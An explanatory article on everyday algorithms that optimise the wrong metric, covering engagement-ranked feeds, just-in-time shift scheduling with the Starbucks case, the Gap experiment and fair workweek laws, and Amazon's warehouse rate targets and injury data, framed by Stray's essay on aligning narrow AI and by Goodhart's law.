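# Optimising everyday algorithms for the wrong metric: work schedules, attention and prices

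## What it means to optimise the wrong metric

Many everyday commercial algorithms optimise, which means they score each possible output and pick the one with the best score. A scheduling program can score staff rosters by cost, a social media feed can score posts by how likely the user is to click, and an online shop can score prices by expected profit. The score is a single number, and it usually leaves out much that matters to the people affected.

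Jonathan Stray's essay *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (2020) discusses these three kinds of system together. Stray was then a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose funding members included Facebook and Google. He wrote that a social media product that maximises user engagement may end up addicting people to clickbait and outrage. Scheduling software that maximises efficiency "may produce erratic schedules that interfere with workers' lives", and algorithms that maximise profit "can end up charging poorer people more for the same product".

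Stray called these problems of alignment. That was a less usual choice of word in 2020 than it may seem now, because researchers who worked on alignment mostly had in mind a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a person. Stray argued that "there are alignment issues with today's existing narrow AI systems too", meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as ranking posts, planning shifts or setting prices. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people concerned want, and Stray's phrase "human values" leaves open which people those are. For example, a roster that does exactly what a shop's owner wants can be badly misaligned with what the staff want.

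Two months later the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, published a short summary of the essay in *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020), its digest of recent work. The summary is blunter than the original, using "leads to" where Stray had written "may" and "can". The results it lists are video platforms "hacking attention", staff on "unrealistic and penalizing work schedules", and poorer people paying more. Which verb is right depends on the evidence, which differs from case to case. The institute also filed all three results under "unintended consequences", which is odd for the third, since by its own account companies charge the higher prices intentionally, to boost the bottom line.

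Gordon Worley had a different complaint, about the essay's title. In a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, he found nothing to object to in the body of the piece but read the title as a claim that picking the right metrics is enough to build aligned AI. He worried that a casual reader would miss how hard it is to get an AI to do what anybody wants in the first place. That seems fair about AGI, but it applies less to a program that sorts posts by a formula, because getting such a program to follow its formula is the easy part. Stray himself thought the problem was much easier for narrow systems than for AGI.

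### Objective functions, metrics and proxies

An objective function is a formula, *f*, that gives each possible output *x* of a system a single score, *f*(*x*). The system tries to find the output with the highest score. In the essay, Stray calls this formula "the machine translation of a human goal".

Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, credits the single-number metric with making general-purpose optimisation possible. A search procedure that only has to compare numbers can work on rosters, prices or posts without being rewritten for each problem. But the software treats two rosters with the same score as equally good, even if one of them has the same employee locking up at midnight and opening the shop at six.

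A metric is a number used to judge how well a system or a team is doing, and engineers often build it into the objective function. A proxy is a metric that stands in for something that matters but is harder to measure. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that every metric is a proxy to some degree. Clicks are used as a proxy for what readers like, test scores for how good a teacher is, and arrests for crime.

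One of their examples shows how easily a proxy can be mistaken for what it is meant to measure. In 2017, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for what in patients' medical records best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors made no medical sense, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records counted a stroke only if the patient had gone to a doctor, got the right tests and ended up with a billing code for it, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

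The most common proxy in online products is engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Technology companies rely heavily on it to infer what users prefer. Thomas and Uminsky object that companies collect these figures on sites designed to be addictive, where users already have a narrow range of options, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would choose in a healthier environment.

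An invented example shows how much the choice of proxy can matter. Suppose a site has three posts and must decide which to put at the top of the page. It knows how often readers who see each post click on it, and how those who read it rate it from 1 to 5.

| Post | Clicks per 100 views | Average rating | Place by clicks | Place by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip with a teasing headline | 12 | 2.0 | 1st | 3rd |
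| Report on a school closure | 8 | 4.0 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Guide to tenants' rights | 3 | 4.5 | 3rd | 1st |

Ranking by ratings reverses the order produced by ranking by clicks, although the posts and readers are the same and the program differs only in which column it sorts by. Out of 1,000 people who see the top post, 120 will click if the site ranks by clicks and 30 if it ranks by ratings. A site that earns money each time someone opens a page therefore has a reason to rank by clicks.

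Ratings are an imperfect proxy too. Only people who opened the post can rate it, many of them won't, and some will give a worthy guide full marks without wanting to read another. Stray warns in his essay that optimising for survey answers alone "is likely to fail in predictable ways".

### How a team's target becomes a term in code

A working feed has to rank posts that hardly anyone has seen yet, so it cannot simply look up their click rates. It predicts them. A statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that a given user will click on a given post, the objective function turns the estimate into a score, and the program sorts the posts by score. If the company then decides that it also cares about ratings, engineers can train a second model to predict those and add its output as another term. For the three posts above, the new objective function might be:

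score = clicks per 100 views + *w* × average rating

Somebody has to choose the weight *w*. With *w* = 1, the gossip scores 14, the school report 12 and the guide 7.5, which is the old order. With *w* = 3, the scores are 18, 20 and 16.5, and the school report moves to the top. The guide reaches the top only at a much higher weight, such as *w* = 12, where the scores are 36, 56 and 57. So a company could set *w* to 1 and truthfully announce that its feed now takes readers' ratings into account, even though every post stayed where it was.

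The decision to add a term generally starts with managers and reaches the engineers later. In the process Stray describes, a company chooses a broad goal, finds a proxy it can collect data on, and judges the product team by that proxy. The team may then write the proxy into the objective function, as Facebook's did after the company adopted a goal of "meaningful social interactions" around the start of 2018. It may also improve the number without changing the ranking formula, for instance by adding a feature that limits screen time.

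For this reason Stray treats the managers and the software together as one optimising system. If a company judges a team by clicks, the team will look for clicks everywhere, including in the formula, the notifications and the page layout. Changing the code but not the team's target may not achieve much, because the same people will keep looking for ways to raise the old number. Stray also acknowledges that it is a simplification to speak of "the" objective function, since a large platform may run dozens or hundreds of optimising components, each with its own. But a few high-level goals usually lie behind them. His example is Groupon, the discount-voucher company, which has many interacting models and a master objective function that matches the company's goals.

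The people a metric affects rarely get a say in choosing it. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, in *What are you optimizing for?*, collected cases of companies changing recommender systems (software that chooses and orders what each user sees) to promote values such as diversity, fairness and well-being. The changes worked for a variety of issues, but the companies dealt with problems one at a time and seldom involved users or anyone else with a stake.

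### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, the best-known warning about metrics, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent seventeen years as a monetary adviser at the Bank of England (VoxEU), was writing about central banking. Thomas and Uminsky write that in the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting another quantity that had moved in step with it. In most cases, the two stopped moving together once the banks did this. Goodhart's version, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that a pattern found in past statistics tends to "collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

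The first reference to Goodhart's law was in his paper on British monetary management for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers. Hoskin (1996) restated it in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording a year later in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart seems a little rueful that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of more serious articles.

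Thomas and Uminsky give a clear example from English hospitals in the 2000s, citing a study by Bevan and Hood. The government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals responded by cancelling scheduled operations to free up staff, leaving patients to queue in ambulances, or putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. According to official figures, 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been.

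It is tempting to put every case of a harmful metric under Goodhart's law, but the fit is often poor. In the hospitals the measure itself went bad, because the recorded waiting time no longer told anyone how long people had waited. A shop that schedules staff to minimise labour cost per sale may find that the measure holds up perfectly well. Labour cost per sale really does fall, and the number goes on meaning what it always meant. It just never included anything about the employees' lives. (Manheim and Garrabrant, for their part, find several distinct failures sheltering under the one name, and the mathematics of what happens to omitted quantities is a subject of its own.)

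A metric can be wrong for the operator's own purpose, as when a site that wants loyal readers optimises for clicks and drives those readers away. It can also serve the operator well but be wrong for other people, as when a roster cuts a shop's wage bill by making its employees' working hours unpredictable.

### Four questions for each case

To tell these apart in practice it helps to ask the same things of every system:

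1. What did it maximise?
2. What did that number leave out?
3. Who bore the harm?
4. Did the operator lose too?

The American bank Wells Fargo, another of Thomas and Uminsky's examples, is a fairly clear case. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured them by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Staff had to maximise this number, which did not account for whether customers had agreed to the products. Under intense pressure, employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. This harmed those customers first, but the bank also lost, because it ended up with a fraud scandal instead of the trust it had wanted to build.

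The answers are often less clear than that. The people harmed may be neither customers nor staff. Stray mentions navigation software that sends cars down a formerly quiet street, where the residents may never have used it. The fourth question is probably the hardest to settle, because the operator tends to gain before it loses. In the invented example, the gossip post gets its 120 clicks today, while the readers who felt cheated by it leave over the following months, which the click rate doesn't measure.

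A company also can't find out whether a new objective would reduce its profits by testing it on old sales data. Stray points out that such a test will always show that aiming at anything other than profit earns less profit, because it assumes that customers and suppliers will behave as they did before, which they may not. He cites organic food, which usually costs more to produce than conventional food but is still 22 to 35 per cent more profitable worldwide. He doesn't claim that treating people well is generally profitable, and there is no reason to assume it in any particular case.

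Many of the systems that raise these questions are simple, and some barely count as AI. The ranking formula above is one line of arithmetic followed by a sort, and a pricing rule can be little more than a table of postcodes. Stray suggests that "autonomous and intelligent systems" might be a better name for them, because "an automated system does not have to be very smart to cause harm". The hospital managers and the Wells Fargo sales staff caused harm by chasing a target themselves. Thomas and Uminsky worry about AI because it chases targets so much more efficiently.

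## Shift-scheduling software in shops

Just-in-time scheduling means setting and changing shifts at short notice so that staffing follows forecast demand. It appeals to shops and restaurants because customers arrive in bursts and an idle assistant costs as much as a busy one. Williams, Lambert and colleagues cite an estimate that labour makes up 85 per cent of the costs a shop can control in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, their report on an experiment at the clothing chain Gap. They add that most scheduling algorithms on the market grew out of research on scheduling machines in factories. Unlike machines, shop workers have commitments outside work, such as collecting children from school.

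### From sales forecast to roster

Products differ, and vendors keep their formulas to themselves, but the process generally runs like this:

1. The retailer takes a store's sales or customer traffic in the same week of the previous year, adjusts the figure for recent trends and the weather, and breaks it down by hour.
2. A second formula converts expected sales into staff. Gap's stores averaged about $125 of sales per hour of labour, so at that rate an hour with $500 of expected sales calls for four people.
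3. The program looks for the cheapest set of shifts that covers those needs and assigns them to employees. Full-time staff get their hours first. Part-timers have usually offered more hours than the store has left, so the program spreads a small number of hours over a lot of people.
4. When the forecast changes, the program or the manager adds, cuts or moves shifts. Some employers also use on-call shifts, for which employees keep the time free and find out a few hours beforehand whether they will work.

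The third step is where the objective function comes in. A simplified version is:

minimise the sum, over all shifts, of hourly wage × length of shift

subject to: staff on duty ≥ staff needed, in every hour

Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, so this formula is an objective function as defined earlier. It leaves out how early employees learn their shifts, whether their hours resemble last week's, and how long they have to sleep between closing the shop and opening it. The program will therefore choose a schedule that saves a dollar, however much it disrupts employees' lives, unless the company adds these factors to the formula. It can add them as conditions, such as at least eleven hours between shifts, or as costs, such as $20 for each late change.

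At Gap, much of the pressure came from the labour budget, which headquarters worked out for each store from the sales forecast before the software scheduled any shifts. The software then filled the hours that the budget allowed. One manager told Williams and colleagues that if a store went over its hours, an email went to the whole district with that store highlighted in red. This illustrates Stray's point that the managers and the software form one optimising system.

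### A one-day example

Suppose a shop opens from 11:00 to 20:00. It needs four staff from 11:00 to 13:00, two from 13:00 to 17:00, and four again from 17:00 to 20:00. That comes to 8 + 8 + 12 = 28 staff-hours. The shop can cover them exactly if two people work all day, two more come in for lunch, and another two come in for the evening. Here is how that compares with two steadier rosters, at an invented wage of $15 an hour and ignoring breaks:

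| Roster | Staff-hours | Wages | Shifts under four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two all day, two for lunch, two for the evening | 28 | $420 | 4 |
| The same, with every short shift extended to four hours | 34 | $510 | 0 |
| Four people all day | 36 | $540 | 0 |

The program picks the first roster, which is $120 cheaper than having four people in all day. Its total doesn't account for the bus trip an employee makes across town for a two-hour shift that pays $30 before tax. The shop could also give one person both a lunch shift and an evening shift, with four unpaid hours in between. That roster also costs $420, so the program would treat it as equally good.

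Suppose the company adds a penalty to the objective for each shift under four hours. Extending an evening shift from three hours to four costs $15 in wages, and extending a lunch shift from two hours to four costs $30. A $10 penalty therefore changes nothing, just as a low weight on readers' ratings left the three posts in their old order. At $20, the program lengthens only the evening shifts, and above $30 it lengthens them all.

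Revisions work the same way. If rain lowers the forecast demand for the evening and only three people are now needed, cancelling one shift saves the shop $45 and costs an employee $45 in wages, when they may already have paid a babysitter. A more accurate forecast would help with last-minute changes like this, but it wouldn't help the person on the two-hour lunch shift, because the lunchtime rush is real.

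### Starbucks in 2014

*Working Anything but 9 to 5* (Kantor 2014), a New York Times article from August 2014, describes what this can be like for an employee. It follows Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old barista and single mother in San Diego who earned $9 an hour at Starbucks. She rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the working week began, and then had to find childcare for her four-year-old son. She had moved out of her aunt's home, partly because of friction over her hours, and had put her degree on hold because she couldn't commit to classes. She was afraid that asking for steadier hours would lead to fewer hours.

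Starbucks used software to determine from sales patterns and other data which of its 130,000 baristas it needed, where and when, according to a story quoted in Quartz's *The rise of robot scheduling is a nightmare for low wage workers*. Fast Casual noted in *Single mom's scheduling woes prompts Starbucks to reassess policies, procedures* (2014) that the story also blamed pressure on managers to keep staffing costs low.

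Starbucks responded within two days. It promised to post hours a week ahead and make its software more flexible, Hill (2014) reported in *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*. Cliff Burrows, who ran its American shops, also promised to address "clopening", in which an employee closes the shop late at night and opens it early the next morning (RetailWire, *Starbucks moderates 'clopening' practices*).

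A year later, Sen and Gleason (2015) reported in *The Grind* that Starbucks employees around the country said little had changed. Sen and Gleason blamed a drive to minimise stores' labour costs, which took precedence over attempts to stabilise hours. Their publisher, the Center for Popular Democracy, campaigns for scheduling reform, so its survey of workers is not a neutral measurement. But the complaint is plausible, because posting a roster four days earlier doesn't make it more regular, and a manager with the same labour budget has the same reason to trim shifts.

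### The Shift Project surveys

The largest body of evidence on how common such schedules are comes from the Shift Project, a research group at the Harvard Kennedy School that surveys hourly workers at big retail and restaurant chains. *Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) uses answers from 87,123 workers at 217 companies, gathered in fourteen rounds between March 2017 and November 2023.

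They report that before new scheduling laws took effect in five places, only 45 per cent of workers there had at least two weeks' notice of their schedules. In the previous month, 65 per cent had a shift's timing or length changed by their employer, 45 per cent worked a closing shift and then an opening shift with less than eleven hours off between them, 24 per cent were on call, and 15 per cent had a shift cancelled.

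Unpredictable schedules are also associated with psychological distress and poor sleep. In the Shift Project's *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, 64 per cent of workers who had had shifts cancelled reported psychological distress, against less than half of those who had not. Three-quarters of the whole sample rated their sleep as fair or poor, and those with unpredictable schedules slept worse than the rest. Schneider and Harknett found that workers without on-call shifts were 8 percentage points more likely to report good sleep than those with them, according to Equitable Growth's *Retail workers' unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality*.

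The group recruits respondents through Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at employees of particular companies. This is clever but leaves room for bias, because only about 1.1 per cent of the people who see an advertisement contribute data, and those angry about their schedules may be more likely to click. Schneider and colleagues nevertheless say that their figures on wages and scheduling closely match government surveys. Williams and colleagues analysed a representative American survey from 2016 and also found that short notice was common. In that survey, 40 per cent of hourly workers knew their schedule a week or less in advance, and 28 per cent knew it three days or less in advance.

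Establishing cause is a bigger problem, because an employer that cancels shifts may also pay badly and treat people badly in other ways, any of which could cause the distress. *Unstable hours, unequal health* also links volatile hours to poorer health, using census survey data that follow people over short periods, but it concludes only that unstable hours "may be" an important risk.

Hardship is even harder to attribute to the schedule. For *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2019) surveyed Gap employees before changing anything in their stores. In the past month, about half had lacked the money for enough food or decent meals. Over the past three months, 12 per cent had been late with rent or mortgage payments, and 19 per cent had put off seeing a doctor or filling a prescription because of the cost. But only 5 per cent of the stores' sales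 and stockroom staff were full-time, so low pay and too few hours could explain much of this even if every shift had been regular. Irregular shifts do make it harder to fit in a second job, which nearly half of those surveyed had.

### The Gap experiment

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties. Gap let researchers test whether a store could offer steadier schedules without hurting its finances, and gave them an unusual amount of internal data.

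After a trial in three San Francisco Bay Area stores, Gap told all its American stores in October 2015 to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts. The main experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. The researchers assigned 25 of them at random and kept the three trial stores in the treatment group, which made 19 treated stores and 9 controls. Because the control stores had to give two weeks' notice too, the comparison measures only the effect of five further practices:

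- an app that let employees swap shifts without going through a manager
- standard start and end times for shifts across the store
- the same days and times for each employee from week to week, as far as possible
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- extra staff, in 13 of the 19 stores, at times when sales data suggested that the store was short of them

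Store managers volunteered for the study and agreed to follow the practices as far as business allowed, but nobody required them to. The researchers did not change the objective function of Gap's scheduling software, which kept generating rosters as before, but managers of treated stores usually overrode part or all of them.

Schedules became a little steadier. The chance that two of an employee's scheduled shifts would start in the same hour rose from 29 to 34 per cent, and the share of shifts whose times changed by 15 minutes or more after posting fell from 46 to 41 per cent. Overall, employees were no more likely to be scheduled for the same days each week. The average employee didn't gain hours, but the 77 part-timers in the core group went from 21 hours a week to 26.

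The changes were modest, but Williams and colleagues estimated that median sales rose by 7 per cent and sales per hour of labour by 5 per cent. Treated stores took in an extra $4,363 a week on average, which comes to $2.9 million over 19 stores and 35 weeks. The only out-of-pocket cost was about $31,200 for the extra staff.

That comparison overstates the financial gain. The $2.9 million is revenue, and Gap still had to pay for the clothes it sold. The $31,200 leaves out the time managers spent on meetings and reworking rosters, and Williams and colleagues warn that a chain-wide change might mean upgrading or replacing the software. Equitable Growth, which helped fund the study, later wrote that profitability had risen by 7 per cent, but the 7 per cent was the rise in sales.

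*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), a later and more cautious paper on the same experiment, compared all the treatment stores with all the control stores, whether or not managers had done as they agreed. This intent-to-treat analysis keeps keen managers from making the practices look better than they are. Sales rose by 3.3 per cent and labour fell by 1.8 per cent, so productivity, measured as sales divided by labour, rose by about 5 per cent (1.033 ÷ 0.982 ≈ 1.05), as in the first report. The best single figure for sales is probably 3.3 per cent, because it appeared in an academic journal and was calculated without regard to how well managers complied.

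Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports a much larger estimated rise in productivity, 16.4 per cent, when the analysis takes account of how closely stores followed the practices. The researchers had not assigned stores to comply more or less closely, so this estimate relies more heavily on the statistical model.

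Stores with steadier schedules sold more clothes because more of the people who came in bought something, and those buyers spent more. Experienced employees were less likely to leave, although overall turnover stayed the same. Managers said that staff on regular shifts knew where the stock was and arrived on time more often, some of them because they now caught the same bus every day. Kesavan suspected that managers had given the steadier shifts to their most experienced people, according to a comment to the New York Times repeated in HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*. If so, part of the gain came from which employees were working, and a store that offered the same schedules to everyone might gain less.

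These results need some caution. The 28 stores had 2,331 employees over the year, but the researchers assigned whole stores, so the sample for the sales results is 28. A refurbishment next door or an unusually good manager could noticeably shift the average of the nine control stores. The five practices came as a package, so nobody can say which of them produced the results. During the study, San Francisco also introduced a scheduling law that covered three treated stores and two controls. The experiment is good evidence that steadier schedules need not cost a shop money, but much weaker evidence that another chain would gain 5 per cent. When the scheduling-software vendor Soon published *Does better scheduling actually pay?* in July 2026, it could verify only this one randomised experiment on business results.

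The benefits to employees were modest. Self-rated sleep quality improved by 6 to 8 per cent relative to the control stores. The evidence on stress, headaches and stomach aches, and money trouble was mixed, and Williams and colleagues found few other average effects on health. Only about half the employees answered the surveys, and those in treated stores knew that their schedules were supposed to have improved. But both groups of stores had already dropped on-call shifts and begun giving two weeks' notice, which may have helped employees more than any of the later changes.

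The researchers also found that the forecast was only one source of the instability. Changes in customer traffic explained just 30 per cent of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. Managers blamed headquarters for much of the rest, citing deliveries that arrived on the wrong day or in the wrong quantity, last-minute changes to promotions, and visits by executives. One manager had used 70 staff-hours preparing for a visit that never took place, which a better objective function in the scheduling program would not have prevented.

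On this evidence Gap had probably been losing sales to cost-cutting and had little chance of noticing. A retailer sees its payroll every week but has no record of the customer who leaves because nobody could find her size. Understaffing also distorts the forecast. If a store has too few staff this year and sells less as a result, next year's forecast is based on the lower sales and the store gets fewer hours, which makes the original decision look correct.

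Gap told the New York Times that it had not committed to scheduling changes like those in the study, but that it would introduce a shift-swapping app. When the experiment ended, it cut the notice period from two weeks to ten days, except where San Francisco's law applied. Near the end of the pilot, it had changed its performance reviews to give more weight to whether managers kept within their payroll hours. Its reasons are unclear. It may have doubted the results or considered the payroll savings more reliable.

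### Predictable-scheduling laws

By the time of the 2026 study by Schneider and colleagues, ten American cities and states had passed "fair workweek" or predictable-scheduling laws. Most of these laws require large chains to give two weeks' notice of schedules, pay extra for late changes, limit closing shifts followed by opening shifts, and offer new hours to existing staff before hiring more part-timers.

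The extra pay for late changes turns disruption into a cost that scheduling software can count. In the one-day example, cancelling an evening shift saved $45. If the law made the shop pay half the lost wages, the saving would fall to $22.50, and a manager who thought the rain might stop would have more reason to keep the shift.

Seattle's scheduling law took effect in July 2017 and was the first to get a large-scale evaluation. It covers shops and restaurants with at least 500 employees worldwide (full-service restaurants also need 40 locations). Schneider, Harknett and Irwin (2021), in *Evaluating the Impacts of the Seattle Secure Scheduling Ordinance*, surveyed 755 Seattle workers before the law and 624 shortly after it, along with several thousand in other cities. They compared the change in Seattle with the change elsewhere to separate the law's effect from nationwide trends. The share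 of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 9.3 percentage points more in Seattle than elsewhere. The share who received pay for schedule changes rose by about 7 points more, which more than doubled it.

A follow-up paper, Harknett, Schneider and Irwin's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (2021), credited the law with wider benefits to workers' health and economic security. In its review, the U.S. Department of Labor points out that the design was nonexperimental and that the workers reported their own outcomes. Something else that happened in Seattle but not in the comparison cities could have produced the same pattern.

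The 2026 study extends this method to five laws, in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia:

| Outcome | Before the laws | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 points |
| Closing shift, then opening shift | 45% | −8 points |
| Shift times changed | 65% | −7 points |
| Shift cancelled | 15% | no clear effect |
| On-call shift | 24% | no clear effect |
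| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | no clear effect |

The results for notice and rest held up when Schneider and colleagues varied the statistical method, but the result for changed shift times was less robust. Even in the best result, a rise from 45 to 58 percent, about four in ten workers still lacked the two weeks' notice that the laws require.

The lack of any effect on cancelled shifts is disappointing, because these are what the extra pay should discourage. Earlier research found that managers were often unsure when they owed it, and that some employers used the ambiguity to avoid paying. A company that doesn't expect to pay the penalty won't change its rosters to avoid it.

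Enforcement may also explain why the effects varied from place to place. Notice improved by 25 points in New York City, which has imposed the largest and best-publicised penalties, but by only 5 in Philadelphia. Schneider and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, and five places are too few to establish it. In Seattle, 44 employers had agreed by July 2024 to pay 10,036 workers a total of $9.7 million, an average of just under $1,000 each, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seventh Anniversary of Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (2024).

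Employers have fought these laws from the start. Many retailers and the Washington Retail Association opposed Seattle's. So did the Full Service Workers Alliance of Seattle, which a lawyer quoted in Legal Newsline's *Seattle businesses subject to fines if schedule isn't posted two weeks* counted among the unions. Schneider and colleagues found no sign that, on average, companies recovered the cost by cutting workers' hours, pay or benefits, which is one worry about such laws. Weekly hours fell by an estimated 0.4 or so, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and wages and benefits did not fall. In Chicago, hours fell slightly and late changes and cancellations rose, but the law there took effect early in the pandemic.

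Other researchers disagree about how the laws affect hours and employment. Yelowitz used a large government survey and found that four of the laws increased involuntary part-time work, though Schneider and colleagues object that his data could not properly identify which workers the laws covered. Kwon and Raman found no reduction in hours or hiring in scheduling records from three employers. Schneider and colleagues surveyed only people who had jobs, so they could not measure whether the laws reduced employment. Pickens and Sojourner found no effect on employment in New York City, where the effects on schedules were among the largest.

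Employers also object that the laws reduce flexibility, but there is little evidence on this. A manager who must pay a penalty for late changes may stop offering extra shifts at short notice, even to people who would have liked them. None of the six scheduling outcomes in the 2026 study would detect this, because the study counts changes to shifts without recording whether the employee welcomed them.

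## Productivity scores for warehouse workers and couriers

In many warehouses and delivery services, software scores the workers, and employers penalise low scores. The workers then do the optimising, by moving faster or missing fewer shifts, whereas scheduling software scores rosters and picks one for shop staff to work. Amazon scores workers in its warehouses, and Deliveroo, a meal-delivery company, used scores until 2020 to rank its couriers in Italy.

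### From barcode scans to a work rate

Much of what the public knows about Amazon's system comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon, but no emails. The workers had answered a call for their stories, so their accounts are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is. The documents are stronger evidence, although Amazon chose which ones to hand over.

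When a worker scans an item, the system records who scanned it and when. Amazon calculates several measures from these records:

- rate, which is the number of items handled divided by the hours worked
- "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans
- "unknown idle time", when a worker is inactive, or logged off for at least 30 minutes in total, without a reason that Amazon accepts

One manager's screen showed two targets for stowing, the job of putting items into storage. Workers had to stow 250 items an hour and take 12 seconds between scans. A worker with a 13-second target said that pauses for stretching, jammed machines and the toilet counted towards his average. If so, meeting a 12-second target requires stowing 300 items an hour, pauses included. If pauses didn't count, a worker could stow 250 items in 50 minutes at that pace and have ten minutes left for them.

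Targets differ by job and building. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee about rates of up to 450 items an hour for picking (taking items out of storage) and 600 an hour at a machine that seals envelopes. The envelope rate is one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

None of these measures includes the strain on a worker's back. The scanner records a pause but not the reason for it, which a manager has to add afterwards. In December 2023, a worker at a warehouse in Washington state had 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back across a building of a million square feet, and he received a written warning for the other 34.

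### What happens to slow workers

Amazon compares each worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5 per cent may face discipline. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that this is very rare. The process covers warehouse staff in entry-level jobs once they have worked 160 hours, or about 16 shifts.

Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. In its published reply to the Senate report, it says it bases expectations on what the team at a site is achieving that week, adjusted for the season and other factors, so it asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. This is a fair defence against the charge that the targets are impossible. But in a group of 200 people, ten are always in the slowest 5 per cent, however fast the group works. If all 200 speed up by a tenth, everyone is more tired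 and ten are still at the bottom. In 2020, Amazon flagged people in the slowest 5 per cent only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, which would spare most of those ten. The Senate committee could not find out whether that condition still applied.

Managers are under pressure too. In several buildings they have to question the slowest workers every shift, and they must explain to their superiors why a site has missed its daily goals. Some workstations have games that advance as the worker speeds up. Amazon says these are voluntary and denies they are meant to make people work faster, but managers were told through an internal auditing program that workers who used them became 20 per cent more productive.

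### Injury rates

American employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid. The usual measure is the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. The Senate HELP Committee calculated Amazon's rate from the logs it files with the federal safety regulator, and took the averages for large warehouses from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more staff |
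|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers this comparison with large warehouses. Its 2023 rate was 36 per cent higher than the average for warehouses of every size, which was 4.8 (the committee puts the gap at 31 per cent). When the committee excluded Amazon from the average, it found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of the other warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023.

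Amazon replies that the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average, so large warehouses are the right benchmark. The committee objects that only 168 of the 419 buildings have more than 1,000 employees, and that Amazon employs nearly 80 per cent of everyone who works in an American warehouse that big, so the benchmark largely reflects Amazon's own workers. Both objections seem sound, but the figures are difficult to reconcile. If Amazon's overall rate of 6.54 applied to 80 per cent of those workers, the other 20 per cent would need a rate below 1 to bring the average down to 5.4, which is hard to believe. Either Amazon's large buildings are safer than its small ones, or injuries are counted differently in the logs and the government survey.

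Amazon also says its recordable rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries that caused workers to miss a day or more fell by 75 per cent. The 28 per cent figure is accurate, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, and the fall from 2017 to 2023 was about 10 per cent. For its parcel-delivery operations, which the government counts separately, Amazon reports a 2023 rate of 6.3 against an industry average of 9.7.

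These comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's warehouses record more injuries than other companies' do, but they can't show that pace is the reason. The warehouses may differ in the goods they handle, the machinery they use and the experience of their staff. Companies may also differ in how carefully they record injuries. The committee suspects that Amazon records too few, which would make the true gap wider. Amazon says federal inspectors found only small clerical errors.

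### Amazon's own studies

In 2020, Amazon researchers on a project called Soteria examined 42 possible causes of warehouse injuries and found that injuries rose with work rate, the number of orders at a site and the total weight lifted. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. The researchers also studied two temporary pandemic policies, a pause in discipline for slowness and more time off, and concluded that both had reduced injuries.

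The Soteria team asked to keep the pause while it continued its research, and to test more flexible time off. Senior managers refused. According to a project document from August 2020, they wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. The team's original aim had been to find policies that reduced injuries. Its new analysis had a different form:

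maximise items handled per hour

subject to: likelihood of injury ≤ a chosen limit

This objective function does not reward making the work safer than the limit. If a better workstation reduces injuries, the best solution is to raise the work rate until the risk is back to its previous level. The team calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without increasing injuries, provided that Amazon filled every vacancy and increased unpaid time off more than sevenfold. The plan also involved far more disciplinary warnings, which the same document had linked to injuries. The Senate HELP Committee saw no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

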